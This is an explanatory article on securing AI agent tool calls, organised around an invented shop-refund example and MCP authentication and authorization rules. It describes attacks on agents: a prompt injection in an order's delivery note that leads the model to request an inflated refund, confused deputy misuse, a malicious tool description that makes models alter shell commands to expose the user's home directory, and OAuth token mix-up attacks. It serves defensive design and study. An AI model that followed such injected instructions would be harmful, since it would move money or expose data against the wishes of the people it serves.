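# Authentication, capability exposure, guardrails, authorization, human review and idempotency in AI agent tool use

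## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and the six questions a system can ask about it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can request actions in other systems, such as looking up an order, editing a file or refunding a payment. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. Other software, not the model, carries out the action, which leaves room for checks before it takes effect. Engineers use at least six kinds of checks: authentication, capability exposure, guardrails, authorization, human review and idempotency. Several of them produce the same "go ahead" result, so passing one is easily mistaken for passing another. For example, a shop may confirm a customer's identity without establishing that it owes her anything.

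### One refund, step by step

In this invented example, an online shop runs a support agent. A customer, Lena, writes that the coffee grinder from order 4471 arrived broken and that she wants her 80 euros back. The agent has two tools: `get_order`, which reads an order, and `issue_refund`, which instructs the shop's payment provider to return money to the customer's card. Refunds are an ordinary use of tools, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists issuing refunds for a lost order among its first examples.

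Lena's message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that shows it tools, runs its calls and returns the results. The harness sends the model the conversation and a definition of each tool, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a formal list of the parameters and their types). In OpenAI's system, these definitions go into the system message, the standing text before the conversation, and count as input like any other text. According to Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, the model receives only the schema and, later, the result, not the code behind the tool.

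The model's first output is a call to `get_order`. The harness runs it and adds the order record to the conversation: one coffee grinder, 80 euros, delivered last Tuesday. On the next pass the model emits this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 80, "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

At this point, Lena's money has not moved. The harness reads the name, finds the matching function in its own code and sends a request to the payment provider. The request includes the shop's credential, a secret that the provider accepts as proof of who is calling. The provider records a refund of 80 euros and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the conversation and runs the model again, and this time the model outputs a sentence telling Lena that her money is on its way. If the output had contained another call, the harness would have carried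 it out and run the model again.

The confirmation is the only record of the refund in the model's input. If the connection drops after the provider records the refund but before the confirmation arrives, neither the model nor the harness can determine from the missing confirmation whether Lena has been paid.

The model does not have to supply every argument. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in values their code already has. In its example, if the application already has the order number, the developer should define `submit_refund()` with no parameters and let the code supply the order. The guide presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents anything written in the chat from redirecting the refund to somebody else's order, provided the code picked the right one.

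### The Model Context Protocol, and how many tools there are

The shop could write both tools into its own harness, or it could use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect the harness to a separate program that offers them. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools. The US National Security Agency's security paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services.

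A client inside the harness sends a server the message `tools/list` to get tool definitions, then sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments to use it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers these messages, the list may vary with the caller's authorization, so two agents can query the same server and receive different tools. Since July 2026, requests no longer depend on a session, and the tool's name is sent in a header that a gateway on the network can read without opening the message. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of that version, presents this as a way for gateways to authorize calls directly. From the name, a gateway can distinguish a refund from an order lookup, but it can't distinguish a refund of 80 euros from one of 8,000 unless the server's developer has marked the amount to be copied into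 a header as well.

MCP defines the message format and leaves most of the checking to whoever builds on it. The specification requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but a server that ignores both can still exchange well-formed messages. The NSA paper points out that authorization in MCP is optional and that the protocol does not itself ensure that a repeated request has no further effect.

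In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public agent tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026, a figure repeated in later work. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gathered 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and a registry named Smithery, then used a language model to discard entries that were not valid MCP servers. Stein also required that the tools be clearly described, which left 19,388 servers. About 36 percent of their tools change something in the outside world; the others read or analyse data. These action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total usage over the sixteen months.

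"Usage" in the study means package downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, and a private tool such as the shop's `issue_refund` would not appear in the count. The study is good evidence of what developers have published for agents and of a shift towards tools that act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents use them.

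### A proposal, not a permission

The `issue_refund` call is a request to refund Lena, which the system can still refuse. In OpenAI's guide, the developer's code takes "actions suggested by the model". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes it a rule that the system must decide whether an action is permitted, using the model's output as one input to that decision.

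One reason for the rule is that permission depends on facts that may not be in the model's input, such as whether the person typing is the Lena who placed the order, whether the shop's rules allow a refund before the grinder comes back, and whether a colleague refunded her over the phone an hour ago. A more capable model would still lack these facts, and even a model that had them all could not grant itself an authority that belongs to the shop.

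Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as an instruction. Suppose someone has typed into the order record's delivery notes that this customer is entitled to 800 euros under a new policy. The `get_order` tool returns the note along with the price, and the model receives both as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the problem to the models themselves, which currently enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. A developer can label the note as data, but the model receives that label as text too. Surapani and colleagues observe that a tool can therefore be both a target and a source of attack. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, and its messages may contain an attacker's instructions.

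A principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity and authority count in a decision. Four parties play a part in Lena's refund. Lena asks for it, a model (probably from an outside company) selects the tool, the harness presents the shop's credential, and the payment provider moves the money. Conventional applications tie permission to an authenticated user and a particular object or transaction. Surapani and colleagues argue that this link weakens when different entities fill these roles. Sometimes the roles overlap, as when an employee runs an agent under her own login and is both the person asking and the owner of the credential. In Lena's case, though, the payment provider receives a valid request from the shop that need not mention her.

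In what security engineers have long called the confused deputy problem, someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in four other countries, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit log looks normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

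### Where a check can stop the call

A check protects nothing unless some component acts on its result. The enforcement point is the component that stops the call or lets it through. For the refund, it could be the harness, a network gateway, or the payment provider's service.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes an enforcement point in the harness called a hook. The harness runs this piece of code before every tool call and waits for its answer. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor already offer hooks. Uchibeke, whose company APort develops such authorization software, stresses that the hook sits outside the model. An injected instruction may produce a request for 800 euros, but it does not get that request past the hook.

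This holds only for calls that go through the harness. A nightly script with the same credential reaches the payment provider directly, so the hook never runs. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the example of a program that posts grades straight to a university's course system without a tool call, so the harness's permission rules never apply. Tools that a model provider runs on its own servers leave a similar gap. Anthropic runs web searches this way, and the developer's application usually receives the record of a search after it has finished.

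A check at the service covers every route to it, though the service has little information about the conversation that led to the request. The MCP specification recommends such a check for stored objects, like a shopping basket, that a call refers to by an identifier. Knowing the identifier does not give a caller any right to the object, so the server should validate the caller's authorization on every call. Similarly, knowing the number 4471 does not entitle anyone to refund that order. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risk of relying on earlier checks with a support-ticket agent that uses permissions granted at start-up. An intruder who takes over one of the agent's components exploits those stale approvals to reach billing and refunds.

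### The six controls

Lena's refund can go wrong in several unrelated ways. The person typing may not be Lena. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. The shop may also have given the model a tool it didn't need, such as one that changes which account receives refunds. Capability exposure is the choice of which tools the model is shown and can request, and with which parameters. Finally, the delivery note may contain an injected instruction. A guardrail, usually a classifier or a pattern rule, checks whether a prompt, an output or a proposed call looks unsafe.

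Lena may be genuine and polite but three months past the return period. Whether she can still get a refund is a matter of authorization, the decision whether a given principal may perform a given action on a given object now. A supervisor may have accepted a refund of 80 euros, but the request that goes out is for 180. Human review is a person's decision to accept or reject a proposed action before it runs, and it covers only what that person saw. Finally, the harness may send the request twice after a dropped connection. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no effect beyond that of the first. A common way to get it is an idempotency key, an identifier the caller sends with the request so that the service performs it at most once.

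| Control | Question | Typical input | Typical output | What it cannot tell you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is calling? | Password, key or token | A verified identity | Whether this caller may act |
| Capability exposure | Which tools can the model see? | Tool catalogue, task | A list of tools | Whether a particular call is proper |
| Guardrail | Does this look unsafe? | Prompt, output or call | A label or score | Whether a harmless-looking call is permitted |
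| Authorization | May this caller do this to this object now? | Principal, action, object, policy | Allow or deny | Whether a retry repeats a completed action |
| Human review | Did a person accept this exact action? | The proposed call | Accept or reject | Whether the reviewer had the authority |
| Idempotency | Has this already happened? | Idempotency key | New or stored result | Whether the first request was right |

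The list is a working synthesis with no single author, and other writers divide the controls differently. The most similar list is a table in the UT Austin slides, which sets four boundaries for an agent publishing grades. The host must be able to interpret the request, the course and students must exist, the agent must have permission to publish, and a person must have accepted this exact release. A correctly formatted request that names real students still fails if the agent lacks that permission. The last two boundaries, policy and approval, match rows above. The slides' table has no row for identity, unsafe-looking content or repetition, although the slides do include a safeguard against using one approval twice.

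A sample refund policy in Uchibeke's paper shows how little a single check may cover. The policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and it denies a refund that exceeds a limit, uses an unsupported currency or has a reason code not on the list. With ordinary limits, Lena's 80-euro refund for a broken grinder would satisfy all three rules, but so would an 80-euro refund for a grinder that somebody else bought or one that the shop had already refunded that morning.

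## Authentication: who is making the call

Authentication supplies the customer's identity, which none of the rules in Uchibeke's sample policy uses. It takes a credential, such as a password, a key or a signed token, together with proof that the caller holds it. It returns an identity, such as "Lena", or a chain of identities when one party acts for another, such as "the support agent, acting for Lena". Surapani and colleagues call authentication necessary but insufficient for deciding whether an agent may act.

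Anyone can type "this is Lena" into the shop's chat, and the model may well accept it without proof. The shop therefore authenticates Lena outside the conversation, when she logs in to her account, and the harness stores the result where chat text cannot change it.

### Four parties with something to prove

An agent's request involves four parties: the user, the agent, the runtime and the model. The agent is the registered application, such as the shop's support agent as distinct from its marketing agent. The runtime is the particular running copy of the harness. The same support agent could run in the shop's data centre and on a developer's laptop, and the shop may want only the data-centre copy to issue refunds. The model holds no secret, so it cannot authenticate itself.

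The fourth party is the tool server, which has to prove its identity to the harness. Otherwise the harness might send Lena's order details, and its own access token, to an impostor. An ordinary HTTPS certificate proves that the server controls its domain name, but it is little evidence of how the server will behave. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) mentions a software package named postmark-mcp that had 15 clean releases before one included code for stealing email. A check that the package came from its usual source would have passed the malicious version too.

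Identifying the agent is hard. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client should give its name with every request, according to Model Context Protocol's change list, but the client chooses that name itself. To get access tokens, it also needs an identifier at the authorization server, which logs users in and issues the tokens. For a long time, many clients got this identifier by registering automatically. Each installed copy typically received its own, so an administrator could see hundreds or thousands of records for a single application, as Model Context Protocol explained when it proposed a replacement.

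In the replacement, the identifier is a web address from which the authorization server fetches a description of the application. This ties the application to whoever controls the address. It works less well for desktop programs that receive the login response on the user's machine, because another program there can present the same address and collect the response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the description alone cannot prevent this impersonation.

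### What each credential proves

The shop's credential at the payment provider is an API key, a long secret string that the provider uses to look up the shop's account. A valid key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, and the sender could be the support agent, a nightly script or a thief. The key does not identify Lena. Many keys work until somebody replaces them.

OAuth is the standard way for a user to let an application use a service without giving it her password. She logs in at the authorization server and consents, and the server issues the application an access token. The token typically identifies the user, the application, the service it is for, an expiry time and one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. It therefore records who is making the call much better than an API key does. However, most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding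 them can use, so an attacker with a stolen token can send requests that look legitimate to the server. MCP's security rules therefore recommend short lifetimes. Lena's consent at login also covers a whole class of actions, and a scope for creating refunds doesn't specify whose order the agent may refund.

A sign-in assertion is a signed statement from an identity provider, the service that manages an organisation's logins, that a certain person has signed in. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension built on these assertions, which became stable in June 2026. An employee signs in once, and her client exchanges the resulting assertion for an access token from the authorization server of each MCP server she uses. She doesn't see a consent screen for each server because the identity provider has already determined, from her groups and role, which ones she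 may reach. Removing that screen also removes the step where people connected personal accounts to work tools by mistake. The assertion is good evidence that she signed in and that her employer lets her use the server, but not that she asked for any particular call.

A stolen proof-of-possession token is useless without the matching private key, because the authorization server ties the token to a key pair and the client signs every request with the private key. In DPoP, a 2023 internet standard for this, the signature covers the request's method and address but not its body, which would contain the 80 euros. Proof of possession also doesn't protect against a manipulated agent. If an injected delivery note leads the model to request 800 euros, the harness signs that request with the same key.

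With workload identity, a cloud platform gives a running program a short-lived credential based on what the program is and where it runs, so nobody has to store a permanent secret next to the code. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration with Trusted Issuer Credentials*, a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would let programs use such credentials to register as OAuth clients. It lists short-lived MCP integrations as one use. A refund server could use the credential to distinguish the harness in the data centre from the copy on the laptop, but the credential would not identify the customer using the harness.

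### Recording that the agent acts for Lena

None of these credentials, used alone, reliably gives the refund server both names. Token exchange can. The internet standard for it, RFC 8693, dates from 2020 and has nothing to do with AI, but it fits the case closely. For Lena's refund, the exchange would go like this:

1. Lena logs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her.
2. The harness sends the authorization server two tokens, Lena's as the subject and the support agent's own as the actor, and names the refund server as the destination.
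3. The authorization server verifies both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this agent act for customers.
4. It issues a new token for the refund server, with contents like these:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "sub": "customer-lena",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds:create"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server that signed the token, and the audience (`aud`) is the server that may accept it. The subject (`sub`) is Lena, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working for her. The refund server verifies the signature, so it gets both identities from a party it trusts, regardless of what the model wrote in the tool call.

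If the support agent hands the job to a refund agent, another exchange can put the new agent in the `act` field and nest the old one inside it. Under the standard, servers must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information for the record. The standard also permits impersonation, where the new token contains only Lena's name and the server cannot tell that an agent was involved, so developers who want the chain have to request it. Even the full chain shows only that the authorization server let the agent act for Lena, not whether she asked for a refund or just the delivery date.

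Many systems skip all this and give the agent one shared service account. The harness then logs in to the refund server as `support-bot`, whoever is chatting. The server can't check whether the person asking is the buyer, because it has no trustworthy record of who is asking. The harness could add a customer number to each call, but the server would have to trust the harness to send the right one. If the model filled in the number, the server would also be trusting anyone who can influence the model. The account needs enough permission to serve every customer, which makes it prone to confused deputy attacks. The log shows thousands of refunds by `support-bot`, and the shop can't cut off one customer's access without cutting off everyone's. A service account is the accurate identity for a nightly stock count, which has no user behind it, but not for Lena's refund, which does.

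### What MCP requires, and how the rules tightened

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no comprehensive authentication scheme. The March 2025 version added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June version required clients to state which server they want a token for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November version added support for finding the right authorization server through OpenID Connect, a common login standard, and let clients ask for further scopes as they need them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

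The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, and despite the title, much of the document concerns authentication. A client must send its token with every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. If the token is missing or invalid, the server returns status 401, which web standards call "Unauthorized" even though the usual problem is that the caller hasn't proved who it is. Status 403 means that the token is valid but lacks the necessary permission, so a developer who fixes a 401 may still get a 403.

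A server must also never forward the token it received to another service. If Lena's refund passes through an MCP server to the shop's accounting system, the MCP server needs a separate token for the second step. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) had already called this forwarding "token passthrough" and labelled it an anti-pattern. The ban stops a token from working where its issuer never intended, but Lena's identity can be lost at each step without an exchange like the one above.

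The July 2026 version added a check on the token's issuer to defend against the mix-up attack, in which a client that uses several authorization servers sends one server's secret to another. Suppose the shop's harness also connects to a parcel carrier, and an attacker controls the carrier's authorization server. When an employee connects the carrier's tools, the attacker redirects her browser to the shop's own login. She recognises the page and approves. The shop's server returns a one-time code, which the harness treats as the carrier's and sends to the attacker. The attacker can then try to redeem it for a token to the shop's systems.

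Under the new rule, the harness records which issuer it expects before it opens the browser. If the response names a different issuer, the harness must discard the response without redeeming the code. Lauber (2026) proposed this check in March in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*. Model Context Protocol's (2026) preview of the release explains that the attack is more common in MCP because one client usually talks to many servers.

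The check can still be skipped, because authorization servers *should* name themselves in the response but don't have to. If a server has advertised that it includes its name and the name is missing, the client must reject the response. If it has advertised nothing and sends no name, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects to require the name in a later version. The check also offers no protection if the client got the expected issuer from an unverified source.

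The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires a client to store its own credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, and never to present them to a different authorization server. If an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these ideas have been part of OAuth practice for years and that the new version mostly makes them explicit for agents. The larger weakness is that authorization in MCP is still optional, and the rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from its environment, and it then usually acts as the owner of the key stored there.

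### Tying a call to the message behind it

A token on every request does not identify the human message that led to the request. The same token can accompany Lena's refund and a hundred calls she never asked for. Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that reduces this problem by authenticating every user message and requiring each call to refer to one, although people sometimes describe such designs as authenticating every call.

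Each user has a secret key. Her device uses it to sign her user identifier, the session, a digest of the message, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway rejects the message if the signature doesn't match, if the random number has appeared before or if the message is older than a set limit, which is 300 seconds by default. The first verified message ties the session to that user, and the gateway refuses messages in it from anyone else. The harness must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call, and the gateway uses it to look up the user and apply her permissions. The harness has its own token, which never counts as a user's.

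Kodathala tested the design on nine cases adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse live agents. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked only the tool and its arguments, in the style of Uchibeke's system, blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do, so a policy that didn't check identity had to permit or forbid it for both. A third version, with delegation tokens and no rules on arguments, blocked none, though Kodathala notes that such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine.

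These results are good evidence that identity and argument rules catch different attacks. They are weaker evidence of how well the gateway would work in practice, because Kodathala built the system, chose the cases and wrote simplified versions of the rival designs instead of running the originals.

The gateway's identity check doesn't protect Lena if she sends a signed message and the agent then reads the injected delivery note, because the call for 800 euros refers to her message and passes. Kodathala makes the same point about a separate test on simulated banking tasks, where the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. A list of known payees stopped them, and any other policy engine with that list would have blocked them too. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent.

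This approach also has practical drawbacks. Every user needs a secret key in advance, which is easier to arrange for a shop's staff than for its customers. And because the gateway verifies signatures with the same key the user signs with, a signature can't prove to an outsider that it came from the user rather than the gateway.

### A valid login and somebody else's order

In a variation of the refund example, Lena logs in with her own password and asks for her 80 euros, but she swaps two digits and types order 4417. That order belongs to Jonas, another customer, who also bought a grinder and is happy with it.

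Lena's login is genuine. The harness presents a token with the right issuer, the right audience and a scope that covers refunds, and the payment provider later accepts the shop's API key. Every authentication check produces the correct result. But `get_order` has put Jonas's order record into the model's input, so his details can end up in a reply to Lena, and `issue_refund` returns 80 euros to Jonas's card for a grinder that works. Lena made a typing error, but someone could do the same deliberately to read other people's orders.

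Authenticating the caller doesn't establish that the call is allowed. That depends on who bought order 4417, which is recorded in the shop's order database and not in any credential in the chain. Some component has to compare the buyer in the database with the customer in the token, for both the lookup and the refund. Authentication makes that comparison possible by supplying a reliable customer identity. With the shared `support-bot` account, the server would have no customer identity to compare with the buyer.

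Asana, which makes project-management software, had a failure of this general kind. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug in it that could have exposed data from one organisation's account "to other Asana MCP users", according to the customer notice quoted in UpGuard (2025). Users could have seen only the kinds of projects, tasks and other objects they had permission to see, but those objects could have belonged to a different company. Asana stated that no hack was involved, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

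Asana took the server offline to fix the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves the status updates, which described the interruption as maintenance from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. The server returned on 17 June, but Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana also asked them to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

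In its notice, Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its code but did not explain how the bug worked. An editor of *NewsBites*, the newsletter of the security-training organisation SANS, attributed it to incompletely enforced access control, which fits the facts in the notice. If so, the server had a valid user and the right type of object but did not check which organisation the object belonged to.

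## Capability exposure: which tools the model can see and request

Once the shop knows it is dealing with Lena, the harness has to choose which tools to show the model. This step, capability exposure, takes the user, the task and a registry of available tools, and returns a list of tools, each with a description and a parameter schema. Lena's refund for a broken coffee grinder needs only two tools, but the shop's registry may include forty others, such as `change_payout_account`, which the finance staff use.

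### How a system builds the list

Several components can shorten the list of tools the model sees. An MCP server can return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, and the harness can drop those that the present task doesn't need. A gateway between them can let through only the tools on an allow-list. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this setup in GitHub's agentic workflows, where the MCP server is read-only and a separate job with its own permissions does the writing.

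AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that computes the list of available tools from the same policies it later applies to calls. When an agent requests the list, the gateway leaves out every tool that the policies would always deny. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* calls listing a "meta action" because the policy engine evaluates it without a call's input parameters, so the list can't be more exact. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to 100 euros. The gateway lists `issue_refund`, since some refunds would pass, but still refuses a call for 800 euros.

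Even on a list as carefully built as this one, a tool's presence therefore means only that some call to it might succeed, not that the agent is allowed to use it. Many lists are cruder and contain everything the server offers.

### What a parameter schema can limit

The schema narrows the requests that a listed tool will accept. The shop could define the parameters of `issue_refund` like this:

```json
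{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 100 },
    "currency": { "enum": ["EUR"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This rules out a refund of 800 euros, a refund in dollars and an extra field naming a different card. The limits hold only if some component enforces them, because the model receives the schema as text and can produce arguments that break it. MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Some model providers also constrain the output as the model writes it. In the strict mode that Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes, the provider turns the schemas into a grammar that the tool call must follow.

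A schema describes one set of arguments at a time. It can't express that order 4471 must belong to Lena, and eight separate refunds of 100 euros would each satisfy it. It also doesn't cover conventions of use, such as when to fill in an optional field. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72 to 90 percent in internal tests.

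Rejecting a call also gives the model information. Under the MCP specification, a server reports an out-of-range value as an error that the client should pass to the model, so that the model can correct the call and retry. This helps when a date has the wrong format. But if the server rejects an injected request for 800 euros, the error may reveal the limit and lead the model to request 100 instead. The `submit_refund()` tool in OpenAI's guide takes no parameters, so the model has no amount to change. For tools without parameters, the MCP specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object.

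### Tool search and three separate benefits

Tool definitions take up space in the model's input, which providers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). In November 2025 Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens of definitions for 58 tools from five common servers, before any conversation had begun. Tool search reduces this by loading definitions on demand:

1. The developer sends every definition with each request and marks most of them for deferred loading.
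2. The provider puts only the search tool and the unmarked tools into the model's input.
3. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments in the full catalogue.
4. The provider adds the full definitions of the matches, up to five by default, and the model can call them.

This typically saves more than 85 percent of the tokens, according to Anthropic, which also warns in its documentation that Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 available. In Anthropic's 2025 tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 percent and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. The newer model gained less, so the benefit may shrink as models improve, but one vendor's internal tests of two models are weak evidence for a trend. Each search also adds a round trip, and Anthropic notes in its guide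 for agent developers that loading every tool is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten. OpenAI also offers tool search for GPT-5.4 and later models.

Shortening the tool list can save tokens and improve the model's choices, but neither benefit limits the harm an agent can do. Deferred loading controls only what enters the model's input, so the model can still find and call every deferred tool. If an injected delivery note mentions payout accounts, the model can search for those words and load `change_payout_account`. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* treats having too many tools as a separate risk and calls for an external check before every tool runs, however the agent came to call it.

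| Measure | Fewer tokens | Fewer wrong choices | Less reachable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer the tool through tool search | Yes | Yes, in a large catalogue | No, the model can still load it |
| Take the tool off the list, but let the server keep accepting calls to it | Yes | Yes | Partly, since ordinary selection no longer reaches it |
| Keep the tool on the list, but have the server refuse the call | No | No | Yes |

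### What a server writes about its own tools

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool, describing how it behaves.

| Annotation | Question | Default | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | true | Show a warning if true |
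| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | true | Scrutinise the output if true |

By default, a client should treat a tool without annotations as one that changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. However, many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

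During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. According to Model Context Protocol's review of the annotations, a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. If the shop wrote its own refund server, it can reasonably use the annotations in its policies. If an employee found the server online, the annotations are informational at best, and any firm guarantee has to come from controls such as network restrictions or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code).

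Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. The shop could truthfully mark `get_order` as read-only, and could also mark it as closed to the outside world because it reads only the shop's own database. But its results include the delivery note, which an outsider may have written. The review applies programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data even if each tool looks harmless alone, so the risk depends on the whole set of tools in use. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to let annotations change between calls and whether to add them to tool results.

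Tool descriptions influence the model more directly than annotations do, and before it calls any tool. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a tool that supposedly describes the user's workstation. Its description tells the model to put an extra command before every shell command, on the pretext that the operating system requires it. The extra command lets everyone on the machine read and write to the user's home directory. The client programs and models tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools, so the malicious tool never had to run.

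A confirmation prompt on the malicious tool would therefore have come too late. The shop would do better to review descriptions before they reach the model, and to raise an alert when a server adds a tool or changes a description, as Trail of Bits recommends. Tool search offers only partial protection. It keeps a malicious description out of the model's input until a search matches it, but the search covers descriptions too, so an attacker can fill one with common keywords to make it match more searches.

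### When the list is old or belongs to somebody else

Until July 2026, an MCP server could change its list of tools during a session. A database server might reveal its `query` tool only after the model had called `connect_database`. Alexander (2026) argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that clients handled sessions too inconsistently to support such changes. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session open for as long as they ran. Clients couldn't safely reuse a tool list from one session in the next, so a program that started many subagents (agents that each take on part of a task) had to fetch every server's list again for each subagent.

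Under the current rules, the tool list must not vary by connection or as a side effect of an earlier request, though servers may still filter it by the caller's scopes. The database server now has to list `query` from the start and make it require an identifier that `connect_database` returns. The model can see `query` before it connects, but every call to it fails until then.

Each list result also includes two caching fields, which Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines. `ttlMs` is the time in milliseconds during which a client may treat the list as fresh. `cacheScope` is either "public", which lets a shared gateway serve the stored list to any user, or "private", which restricts it to the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* explains that the scope is mandatory because older servers had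 no safe default. For the protocol's Python toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lists the defaults as a lifetime of zero and a private scope.

Suppose the harness fetches a tool list with a five-minute lifetime at 10:00. At 10:01, after a wave of fraud, the shop removes `issue_refund` from the list for chat agents. Unless the harness receives a change notification, the model still has the tool at 10:03 and may request Lena's refund. The refund will go through unless the shop has also withdrawn the agent's permission at the server. The same could happen at 10:10 if the harness cannot fetch a new list, because a client may keep using an expired list when fetching fails.

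Sharing a cached list can also expose tools to the wrong agent. If the server mistakenly marks a finance employee's list as public, a gateway may pass it to Lena's support agent. The agent's model can then see the name, description and parameters of `change_payout_account`, and may try to call it. The list contains no credential, though, so the call goes out with the support agent's own token, and a server that checks the token refuses it. The mistake is dangerous only if the server relied on keeping the tool's name from customers' agents. MCP therefore forbids servers from relying on the cache setting alone to prevent unauthorized access. If the finance employee's agent instead gets Lena's shorter list, the employee loses some tools, but nobody gains any authority.

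### Filtering the list and then checking the call

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose using the user's request for two separate decisions. They start from the premise that an agent's credential often permits much more than its task requires. A company may let its agent both read and export records, but the agent doesn't need the export tool when a user asks for a summary.

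A gateway derives an "intent certificate" from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, tool results and earlier model output can't contribute to it, so an instruction in a delivery note gains no authority of its own. The certificate specifies the kinds of action, the objects, the limits and an expiry time. For Lena, it might permit a refund on order 4471, up to 80 euros, within the next few minutes. The gateway uses it first to filter the list and later to judge each call:

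```
tools shown   = tools the static policy allows ∩ tools the certificate allows

call eligible = the static policy allows the call
                AND the certificate is valid
                AND the tool, arguments and expected effect fit the certificate
```

The static policy is the set of permissions the agent has regardless of the current request. Because the list is an intersection, a faulty certificate can't reveal a tool that the policy hides. The certificate can still be too broad. If the software that interprets Lena's message misses the amount, the certificate may allow a refund of any size that the policy permits.

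A small simulation with seven invented tools and twelve tasks separates the effects of the two steps. Five of the tasks were ordinary requests, and seven were attacks or ambiguous requests.

| Control in use | Unneeded high-risk tools shown, total over all tasks | Unsafe executions, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 33 | 7 |
| Filtered list only | 0 | 2 |
| Check on each call only | 33 | 0 |
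| Filtered list and check on each call | 0 | 0 |

Even with every unneeded high-risk tool hidden, the filter could not catch calls that used a suitable tool with arguments beyond the request, such as an inflated amount. This is the clearest evidence against treating visibility as permission. It is more a demonstration than a measurement, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the tasks and the rules that decided their outcomes.

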